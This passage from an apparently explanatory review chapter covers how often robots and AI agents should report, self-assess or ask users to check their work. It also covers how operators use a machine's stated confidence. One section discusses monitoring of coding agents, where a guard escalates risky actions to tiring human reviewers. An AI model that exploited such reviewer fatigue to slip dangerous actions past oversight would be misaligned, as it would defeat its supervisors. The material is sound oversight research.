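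## How often should the machine report?

A robot can continuously display its confidence on the supervisor's screen, send a report every few minutes, send one only when something unexpected happens, or wait for the supervisor to ask. All four policies take some of the supervisor's attention and can leave them with outdated information.

| Policy | Cost in attention | How the information goes stale |
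|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | The supervisor has to keep looking at it | A change goes unnoticed until the next look |
| Fixed intervals | Every report takes time to read, even when nothing has changed | A change goes unreported until the next report is due |
| Event-triggered reports | Low while all goes as expected, but reports can arrive at a bad moment or all at once | A change that doesn't set off the trigger goes unreported |
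| Reports on request | None until the supervisor asks, but they have to remember to ask | The last answer keeps getting older |

### Choosing an interval

A short calculation shows how attention and staleness trade off. Suppose a report takes $a$ seconds to read and conditions change in some important way $\lambda$ times a minute on average. Suppose also that each minute with outdated information does as much harm as losing $c$ seconds of attention. If the robot reports every $T$ minutes, a change waits $T/2$ minutes on average for the next report. The total cost per minute is

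$$C(T) = \frac{a}{T} + \frac{\lambda c T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2a}{\lambda c}}.$$

With 5-second reports, one change every 30 minutes and $c = 60$, the best interval is about 2.2 minutes, and the supervisor reads about 13 reports per change. If changes happen a quarter as often, the best interval only doubles, so the supervisor reads about 27 reports per change. Fixed intervals are therefore least efficient when trouble is rare. The same formula applies to a continuous display if $a$ is the time each look takes and $T$ is the time between looks.

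A trigger that caught every change would send one report every half hour. It could also send a false report about every 70 seconds and still do as well as the best fixed schedule. This comparison favors the trigger because it counts only reading time and ignores that people who get a false report every minute soon stop reading them.

Computing time limits all four policies. In the tests in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot took 46 seconds on average to recalculate its chance of success, which is too slow to keep a continuous display up to date.

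### Using surprise as a trigger

A robot can avoid most of these calculations by first making a check that requires much less computation. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes an algorithm in which the robot compares what it observes with what it predicted, and recalculates its confidence only if the two disagree. The paper's example is a robot that delivers supplies after a disaster, across ground with craters that damage it and dust that interferes with its sensors.

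Before the task, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Take in a model of the world, a task, the results that count as acceptable, and a threshold $\delta$ for surprise.
2. Simulate the task from the starting position. This gives a probability distribution for each monitored quantity, such as the number of craters in view, at every future time step.
3. Store these predictions.
4. Use them to calculate the robot's confidence, by the outcome assessment described earlier.
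5. Report that confidence to the operator.

During the task, it repeats the following steps:

6. Observe the current state.
7. Look up the stored prediction for this time step.
8. Calculate a surprise index for each monitored quantity and keep the lowest.
9. If the lowest index is no higher than $\delta$, simulate the rest of the task from the current state, replace the stored predictions, recalculate the confidence and report it.
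10. Otherwise, continue without a report.

The surprise index of an observation is the total probability of all the outcomes that the model considered less likely than that observation:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e' :\, p(e') < p(e)} p(e').$$

A low index means a surprising observation. Suppose the robot predicts how many craters it will see at the next step, and the threshold is 0.05:

| Craters seen | Predicted probability | Surprise index | Report? |
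|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | Yes |

The index resembles a p-value, the statistic scientists use to judge whether data fit a hypothesis, but it leaves out the probability of the observation itself. That matters when there are only a few possible outcomes. Even if the model is right, the robot in this example will see two or three craters 10% of the time, so it will send twice as many false reports as you would expect from a threshold of 0.05. An ordinary p-value would be 0.10 for two craters, so only three craters would trigger a report.

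For a continuous quantity such as position, a correct model produces an index below 0.05 in 5% of checks. If a robot checked every second and its prediction errors were independent from one second to the next, it would send an average of three false reports a minute, far more than the break-even rate of one every 70 seconds. But a robot that is slightly off course will probably still be off course a second later, so its errors come in runs, and the actual rate of false reports may be different. A designer should therefore set the threshold by counting false reports on ordinary trips.

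A surprise can also be good news, such as when a robot that expected three craters sees none. The trigger shows only that the old estimate may be wrong, and the new simulation shows whether it was too high or too low.

### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir first tested the algorithm without people. Their simulated robot chose among three delivery points on a 50-by-50 grid and could see obstacles up to 10 squares away. One version chose at random, another assessed its confidence once and went to the most promising destination, and a third could also reassess and change destination along the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten time steps without the robot's knowledge.

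When the obstacles were fixed, one assessment worked as well as repeated ones, and both beat random choice. When the obstacles moved, the event-triggered version made significantly more deliveries than the other two. In a second experiment, Conlon and colleagues added or removed obstacles partway through, and the robot's confidence fell when the task got harder and rose when it got easier.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment* then compared seven thresholds on a simulated robot that had 60 seconds to drive a set route. On the way, the robot met a patch of rough ground and then a wall, neither of which was in its model. With a threshold of zero, it reported once, before it set off, and with a threshold of one, it reassessed at almost every opportunity, much like a robot with a fixed schedule. Higher thresholds kept the estimates closer to those of a robot that reassessed at every step (the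 correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86).

Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, about 15,000 times less than a reassessment, which took 46 seconds. That is a long time on a 60-second drive. The researchers excluded assessment time from the 60-second limit, which made sense for comparing thresholds but hid a delay that a supervisor would notice.

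In the live tests, a four-wheeled robot drove about four metres across a laboratory, with sandbags across its path in some runs and a cardboard box blocking it in others. Across 20 runs in each condition, the surprise index was significantly lower when the robot's model omitted the sandbags or the box than when it included the sandbags. The tests confirmed that the trigger responds to real obstacles, at least when they carry printed markers that the robot's camera can recognize.

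The part of the study with a human supervisor was only a demonstration. The paper's first author played the supervisor in ten runs, with the threshold set at 0.05. A box appeared in front of the robot, which stopped, reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed itself, reported "very good confidence" and drove to the goal. Because the supervisor knew what each message meant and when the box would appear, the runs can show that the parts work together, but not whether reports like these improve other people's decisions.

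In the demonstration, the robot stopped before it began to reassess, so it could have sent "path blocked" immediately and its new confidence once it had finished the calculation. A supervisor with a video feed and a steering control may not need the second message to know what to do.

The right threshold depends on the job. The researchers suggest a more sensitive one for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a food-delivery robot, which would annoy customers if it stopped to reassess too often. What the robot monitors matters just as much. A robot that monitors only its position will not detect that its battery is draining too fast until it slows down. A trigger can also respond to the operator instead of the robot, as with cues that appear only when a system detects that the operator trusts the robot too much.

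Since silence could also mean that the monitoring program has crashed, the display could include a small light that blinks as long as the program is running. This would reveal a crash without adding another report to read.

### Scheduling checks on an AI agent

Surprise is a less useful trigger for reports when an AI agent makes a mistake without noticing. If the agent selects 9 July instead of 4 July on a hotel website and carries on, it may see nothing unexpected afterwards. The user has to find the error, and a designer can decide in advance when to ask the user to check.

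In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat reporting frequency as a problem of saving the user's time. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, people usually checked the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

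The more steps the agent takes between checks, the more work an early error can spoil. But every check takes time, even when nothing is wrong. To find the best balance, Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time to finish the task. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The expected time consists of:

- the time for the check itself;
- if every step since $i$ was right, the expected time to finish from $j$;
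- if the first error was at step $m$, the time to inspect the steps up to $m$, explain the correction and redo steps $m$ to $j$, plus the expected time to finish from the last correct step, $m-1$.

If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the formula is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\bigl[(m-i)\,t_{\text{inspect}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\bigr].$$

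Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that steps $i+1$ to $j$ are all correct, and $q_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. $V(i)$ is the lowest $T(i,j)$ over all possible next checks, and $V$ is zero after the final check. A computer solves the formula backwards from the last step.

In the paper's example, an agent takes five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, so the chance that all five succeed is about 32%. Each check, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. Correction time can be ignored because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

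Once everything up to step 3 has been verified, checking after each of the last two steps takes 3.06 units on average, while a single check at the end takes 2.39, so the extra check isn't worthwhile at 85% reliability. The first two steps are less reliable. In the schedule that Zhou and colleagues print, a user who has verified step 1 checks after steps 2 and 3 and then at the end. Their formula doesn't quite reproduce this schedule. With the same numbers, going straight from step 2 to the end takes about 3.2 units, and checking after step 3 first takes about 3.7.

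### Did the schedule save time?

In a study of 48 people, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They simulated the agent so that they could control its speed and mistakes. It filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
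| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Overall, intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end, and seven preferred the single check. Participants spent more time on checks in total but less on each one, because they had only the latest steps to consider.

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The comparison appears to cover only runs with a planted error. In a run without one, extra checks can only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller. The study compared the calculated schedule only with a single check at the end, so it can't show whether that schedule beats a simple rule such as checking every four steps.

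The schedule also depends on users noticing errors when they check a step. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The schedule depends on accurate success rates too. For a 16-step image-editing task, the formula schedules a check after nearly every step if the agent is right 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, if it is right 99% of the time. An agent that is right 90% of the time but is rated at 99% would be checked only at the end, even though at least one step would go wrong in 81% of its runs.

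A more basic limitation is that the formula minimizes time, not harm. Even an agent that really is right on 99% of steps makes an error in about 15% of 16-step tasks. A check at the end is soon enough to catch a wrong item in a shopping cart, but too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or emailed the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors besides time to the formula and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent.

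### When each question makes the next answer worse

Zhou and colleagues' formula treats the user's tenth check as being as careful as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if reviewers tire. An automatic guard gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. Turan assumed that the person catches a dangerous action with probability

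$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the number the person can do before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches half of all dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, chosen to be hard to judge, of which 83 needed approval or should have been blocked.

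| Reviews before tiring ($C$) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A middle rate of escalation was safest in all three cases. A guard that escalated too little let dangerous actions through itself, while one that escalated too much tired the reviewer with harmless actions.

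The simulation involved no people. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The starting point looks far too optimistic, because Turan's most exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while the testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% early in a session. The curve also assumes that reviewers don't recover during breaks. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the best rates in the table are no guide to ordinary work, where most actions are harmless.

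The reasoning is still useful if attention declines at all, because it shows how much each question reduces the reviewer's chance of catching later dangers. On the sloping part of Turan's curve, one more review lowers the chance of catching each later danger by two percentage points. If the reviewer still has ten dangerous actions to come, that is a loss of 0.2 expected catches. The machine should then ask a reviewer who is 90% reliable only about actions with more than a 22% chance of being dangerous ($0.2/0.9$), assuming that all dangers are equally bad. The alert threshold therefore depends on how many questions the reviewer has already answered and how many important ones are still to come.

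### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents and users stop each other in ordinary use. It analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the software asked users to approve each action by default. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months.

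A machine can take many actions in a single turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, finds that each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Messages from users who seemed expert in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the software for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. At the typical four turns a session, an experienced user would interrupt about one session in three.

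Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they supervised the same way new users do.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself sorted the reasons for a sample of these stops:

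| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
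| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

About one stop in nine was a request for approval. In most of the others, the agent needed information or preferences it could not supply itself, so it would still have to stop even with an automatic safety check.

These figures measure how often the agent asks, but not whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some questions may be unnecessary and that features of the software may affect how often the agent stops. A better measure would be how often an answer changes what the agent does next. If users almost always pick the option the agent would have chosen anyway, the agent could skip most of those questions. This measure would still miss cases where the agent didn't ask but a user's answer would have changed the plan.

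Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making an assumption. It also describes Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan for approval before it starts. This replaces many small checks with one large check at the start, when Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that catching an error saves the most time. But a user who approves a good plan can still miss a step that the agent later carries out badly.

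Claude Code's auto mode is closer to event-triggered reporting, because it usually involves the user only after it blocks an action. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which uses this mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action.

### Asking questions to keep people alert

If a machine rarely needs help, its operator may lose track of what it is doing and be unprepared when it does. In *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy in which a robot asks for advice it doesn't believe it needs. They call this performative autonomy, because the robot acts as if it were less capable than it is.

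In the first experiment, about 264 people watched a simulated robot move cargo around the International Space Station for eight minutes. Every 80 seconds, the robot found one of three cargo berths blocked. For some participants, it silently chose the best alternative. For others, it proposed that alternative and asked for a yes or no, or asked them to choose among the options. Meanwhile, everyone did a number-memory task that was easy, moderate or hard.

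From time to time, the researchers hid the screen and asked which berth was blocked. Participants with the silent robot were right 44% of the time, not much better than the 33% they would have got by guessing. Those who got yes-or-no questions were right 60% of the time, and those who chose among options 62%. The questions did not raise the workload that participants reported.

The second experiment, with 318 people, used a faulty robot that sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked and made the wrong choice in at least three of five placements.

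| Memory task | Silent robot | Yes-or-no questions | Choice of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| Hard | 38% | 38% | 57% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers about the blocked berth. Offering a choice helped people who were busy. When the memory task was easy, yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy to no better than guessing. With the moderate task, the type of question made no clear difference.

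People also did worse with yes-or-no questions. Their answers led to the right action 54% of the time, compared with 78% when they chose among options, and they took 16 seconds to answer instead of 9. Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question can take more thought because the person has to work out the best option and then compare it with the robot's. If they said no, the robot also asked a second question. A proposal based on a mistaken view of the berths may also have misled people about which one was blocked.

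This makes the technique hard to recommend for its most obvious purpose. A robot that is always right can safely use either kind of question to keep its operator alert, but it needs an alert operator least. A robot that sometimes makes mistakes it can't detect would do better to offer a choice, but a choice doesn't show which option the robot would have picked, so the operator may not discover that the robot's judgment is faulty.

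The experiments also did not include a robot that announced what it was doing without asking a question. Participants with the silent robot received neither the question nor the information in it, so a short statement such as "Berth 2 is blocked; using berth 3" might have worked as well as a question. The sessions were short, with a handful of questions each. Over a mission of several months, an operator could learn that the robot manages well whatever they answer, and stop thinking much about its questions.

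## Do operators adjust their reliance to the confidence a machine states?

In most experiments, people accept more of a machine's advice when it states high confidence, and they check more or take over sooner when it states low confidence. But an operator can respond to every change in the confidence figure and still make decisions no more accurate than those of someone who never sees it.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

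Counting how often people accept advice can't show whether they accept the right advice. Suppose an aid recommends one of two plans and is right 75% of the time. Two operators each accept 80% of its recommendations:

| Operator | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| B | 95% | 35% | 88% |

Researchers separately record how often an operator accepts right advice and how often the operator rejects wrong advice. They need both figures because someone who accepts everything gets a perfect score on right advice. The sensitivity measure $d'$ combines the two if accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. An operator who accepts advice regardless of its quality scores 0, while one who can usually tell good advice from bad scores about 2.

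When a machine acts instead of giving advice, researchers can measure who does the work. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, count the moves that a robot and its operator each make:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}.$$

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the control proportion is 0.5. A value of 1 means the robot made every move, and −1 means the person did.

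This measure shows whether people hand over more work as stated confidence rises, but not how much they should hand over, which depends on the penalties. In the experiment, participants guided a simulated robot across a grid and began each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, and 0.1 for every square they drove by hand. Driving 30 squares by hand would lose them 3 points, so even if it were perfectly safe, it would be worthwhile only if the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing alone. A participant who drove all 30 squares because the robot had a 40% chance of failing would be adjusting in the right direction, but too far.

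A stricter test compares the team with whichever partner does better alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort products by length on a screen, first alone and then with an automatic aid. One aid was more accurate than the students and the other was less accurate. All the students practised with feedback, but only half continued to learn after each decision whether they had been right. The table converts the measured sensitivities into approximate accuracy, assuming no bias towards either answer.

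| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Poor | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

Both groups mixed the aid's judgment with their own, although students with the good aid could have reached 90% by copying it and students with the poor aid could have kept their 81% by ignoring it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they give some weight to a poor one and still feel obliged to contribute alongside a good one. Neither aid stated its confidence in individual decisions. Such a figure could, in principle, show people when to defer and when to decide for themselves.

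### Why a higher trust rating proves little

Many studies ask people how much they trust a machine instead of measuring what they do with it. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback made students rely more on the good aid and decide more accurately. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this improvement, because their average trust was 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without.

Students who trusted their aid more after practice later relied more on its "pass" signals, but the correlation was only 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in that reliance.

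Even if trust ratings predicted reliance perfectly, they would not show whether that reliance was appropriate. If a study reports only a rise in trust, operators could be relying on the machine more appropriately or relying on it too much.

### Drivers and pilots

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath had people do other tasks in a driving simulator while an automated system drove. Some saw a stylized uncertain face when the system was unsure. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision than drivers who weren't shown the face. They also understood the situation better and gave the automation higher trust ratings.

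Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) displayed the car's uncertainty on a scale of seven bars. According to the summary in *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers who didn't, but took over faster when they had to. They also gave lower trust ratings. The displays appear to have helped in both experiments, although trust rose in one and fell in the other.

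Kunze and colleagues' own display, the heartbeat described earlier, showed many more levels. The heart rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to 91. Half of the 34 drivers were meant to see the heartbeat. Each driver faced one failure in a 20-minute drive, with a takeover request seven seconds before a collision. Drivers with the display adjusted how much they watched the road as the level of uncertainty changed, and they took over more safely. But the screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the heart rate went up, and a flash without any information about the level might have prompted drivers to look back at the road just as well.

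The best evidence from professional operators comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and responding to ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment.

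Pilots whose display showed the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. The comparison group knew the aid's overall reliability, so the benefit came from learning when the aid was likely to be right.

In this experiment, however, the aid's confidence was an unusually strong guide to its accuracy. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If there are two possible responses, a pilot who does the opposite of every low-confidence recommendation will be right 75% of the time. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was correct.

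A designer who knew that an aid was right only 25% of the time in some identifiable situation would program it to recommend the other response, so a well-designed aid is likely to show smaller differences in confidence than the aid in the experiment did. The experiment shows that pilots can use large differences in confidence, but it is weaker evidence that they would benefit from smaller ones.

### A robot's estimate before it sets off

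Conlon and colleagues' grid experiment tested confidence reports that a robot made before a task. Each report was one of five phrases, from "very bad confidence" to "very good confidence", based on 100 simulated runs. The 155 online participants could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. They could see only the parts of the map that were near the robot or already explored. Every participant also did some tasks without reports.

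Across 904 tasks, teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without them. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become cancelled missions rather than successes. The scoring deducted 3 points for cancelling and 5 for failing, so giving up on a nearly hopeless task was sensible, but a rescue team would want to know how many more robots arrived.

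Participants did more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "good" or "very good" ones, as the reports were meant to encourage. Trust ratings were slightly, but not significantly, higher when the robot gave reports. By comparison, participants whose robot drove well rated its reliability and capability at least one standard deviation higher than those whose robot drove erratically.

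The experiment also tested unreliable reports by having the robot choose its confidence phrase at random for some participants. They still tended to follow the reports, taking over when the robot stated low confidence and handing over when it stated high confidence. An operator needs many tasks, and some record of how each one turned out, to discover that such reports are worthless.

### A better forecast, only partly used

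Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, measured how much of the information from a machine its user takes in. They showed students radar images of storms and asked whether a flight path would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. The students also rated their confidence in each answer. Some saw only the radar image, which was 15 minutes old. Others also saw a simulated tool's estimate of the probability that the path would meet the weather. The tool had one of three levels of accuracy.

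The table below shows the results for 324 students. The Brier skill score is the fractional improvement over the radar-only group, $1 - \text{BS}/\text{BS}_{\text{radar only}}$. The last column compares the students' improvement with what they would have achieved by matching the tool's Brier score.

| Tool | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score | Brier skill score | Share of possible improvement |
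|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | – | 0.24 | – | – |
| Present-day accuracy | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 33% |
| Moderately better | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 40% |
| Far better | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 50% |

The students clearly used the probabilities, and better probabilities helped them more. But the improvement of 0.41 required a tool that Parmar and Thomas think can't be built without considerable technological innovation. With a tool as accurate as current forecasting allows, the improvement was only 0.08.

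Every group also did worse than its tool. The radar-only group scored 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for guessing. The other students would have done better if they had adopted the tool's probability, but they seem to have given weight to their own reading of the radar, which had little predictive value.

Trust ratings were again a poor guide. Students with the present-day tool gave an average rating of 4.02, slightly below the 4.16 from students with no tool. The moderately better tool and the far better one got almost identical ratings, 4.57 and 4.58, although the far better tool's Brier score was less than half the other's. Parmar and Thomas suspect that their questionnaire, written for automation in general, did not suit a tool that displays probabilities.

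### Adjusting without improving

Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that people could respond to stated confidence without making better decisions overall. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the aid labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students learned beforehand that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, respectively, and the labels were accurate.

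Every student also used two versions of the display. One showed how the aid weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The more transparent version also showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores, so an attentive student could see, for instance, that it had left the rain on one route out of its calculations.

| Comparison | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
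|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Confidence labels | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| Less transparent display | 86% | 72% | 1.81 |
| More transparent display | 91% | 73% | 2.15 |

Transparency improved the students' decisions, mainly by helping them accept correct advice. It did not help them reject wrong advice more often. The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

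Students were more sceptical when the aid's stated confidence was lower. When advice was labelled "somewhat confident" rather than "highly confident", they rejected more of the wrong advice (74%, compared with 64%) but also accepted less of the right advice (87%, compared with 91%).

The design left little room for the labels to help. In practice missions without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. If they had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation, which was right 90% of the time, and decided alone otherwise, they would have chosen correctly about 86.5% of the time. The acceptance and rejection rates imply that students without labels were already right about 84% of the time, and students with labels about 85%. An experiment of this size could easily miss a benefit of one or two percentage points.

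A designer can make the same calculation for any aid. If a share $w_k$ of the advice comes with confidence level $k$, advice at that level is right with probability $c_k$, and the operator alone is right with probability $h$, then an operator who picks the better option each time is right with probability

$$A = \sum_k w_k \max(c_k,\, h).$$

Stated confidence can change this operator's choice only if $c_k$ is above $h$ at some levels and below it at others. If the labels had meant 95% and 85%, the students should have accepted everything, so the labels would have been useless to them. The formula uses the same $h$ for every level, which may be wrong, since cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. It also leaves out combining both judgments, which could be more accurate than either alone.

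Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with blue and orange dots also found no benefit from an aid stating its certainty, in any of the forms they tested. Wiczorek and Meyer list one of these experiments among several in which people with an aid detected less than the aid would have alone. People who underuse an aid this much would gain more from accepting its advice than from more detail about its certainty.

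In other cases, people adjust to confidence in a way that looks right but makes them less accurate. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then stated 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that the image contained an enemy target, and these figures were calibrated. When the images were clear, the students reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of cases respectively.

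The students seem to have matched their reports almost perfectly to the aid's confidence, which is not the best strategy. A person with no other information should report a target every time the aid is 75% confident, and will be right 75% of the time. Someone who reports a target in a random 75% of those cases will be right only 62.5% of the time. The students had also seen the image, but their average results imply that they were right in about 70% of cases at both 75% and 25% confidence, so they would have done better by always following the aid.

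Spain and Bliss treat a rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence. With clear images, students reported a target in 63% of the target-free images when the aid was 75% confident, and in 26% when it was 25% confident. But only 6 of every 24 images were target-free at the higher confidence, compared with 18 at the lower. Students therefore raised slightly fewer false alarms at the higher confidence, about four per 24 images instead of five. A person who expects more targets should accept a higher false-alarm rate, so the higher rate is not by itself a sign of misuse.

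Results from other kinds of work are just as mixed. In *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (2022), Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues asked ten construction experts to plan a renovation with a prediction tool. The experts adjusted their reliance to the reliability it displayed and became more willing to make provisional decisions. With only ten people and an invented project, the study provides little evidence on whether their decisions improved. Fröhlich and colleagues also cite a sonar experiment in which confidence cues brought no improvement, and a test of automatic form-filling on phones in which people made more errors when they saw how reliable each entry was.

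### Does it help more when people are busy?

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a machine's stated confidence may be more useful to people who have a second task. The students they tested had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do, so they could check every recommendation, whereas a busy operator has to choose which ones to check.

The figures from their experiment show why this could matter. Suppose an operator has time to examine only half of the recommendations, is right 83% of the time on those, and accepts the rest. Examining a random half would give 79% correct decisions, while examining only the "somewhat confident" recommendations would give 86.5%. The labels would then raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, several times the gain possible for the students who had time to check everything.

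The driving experiments fit this explanation, since people were doing other tasks and had to decide when to look at the road. The test of graded alarms in which people saved time by checking fewer of the red alerts fits it too. But a second task isn't necessary for a benefit, since Parmar and Thomas's students had none and still benefited from the tool's probabilities. It also doesn't guarantee a benefit, since an extra level of alert did not help Colcombe's pilots, who had other tasks.

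A display also takes some of the attention it is supposed to save, as the heartbeat display used by Kunze and colleagues did. To test the suggestion properly, researchers would need to give people the same aid with and without confidence information, and with and without a second task. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of being busy from differences between tasks involving cars, storms and vehicle missions.

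### What readers infer from a model's wording

A language model usually conveys confidence through how it writes, even if it never gives a number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' estimates of whether those answers were right. The study measured a calibration gap, which is the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's, and a discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well each can tell right answers from wrong ones.

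People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

People in the vehicle experiment had accurate information about confidence but gained little from it. Readers of an ordinary explanation may never receive that information, because the model writes just as fluently when it is guessing. A coding agent that describes a doubtful repair in three assured paragraphs could leave its user more confident than one that writes "I changed line 40, but haven't tested it."

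Rewording a model's output can only convey the confidence estimate the model already has. If that estimate is wrong, hedged language will repeat the error and make it more believable.

People also judge a confidence figure by its source. Spain and Bliss told some students that their aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students reported a target in 85% of cases with the "advanced" system and 74% with the "obsolete" one. The figure was equally accurate for both groups. A company that advertises its agent as an expert may therefore make users respond more strongly to the same stated confidence.

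### When the stated confidence is wrong

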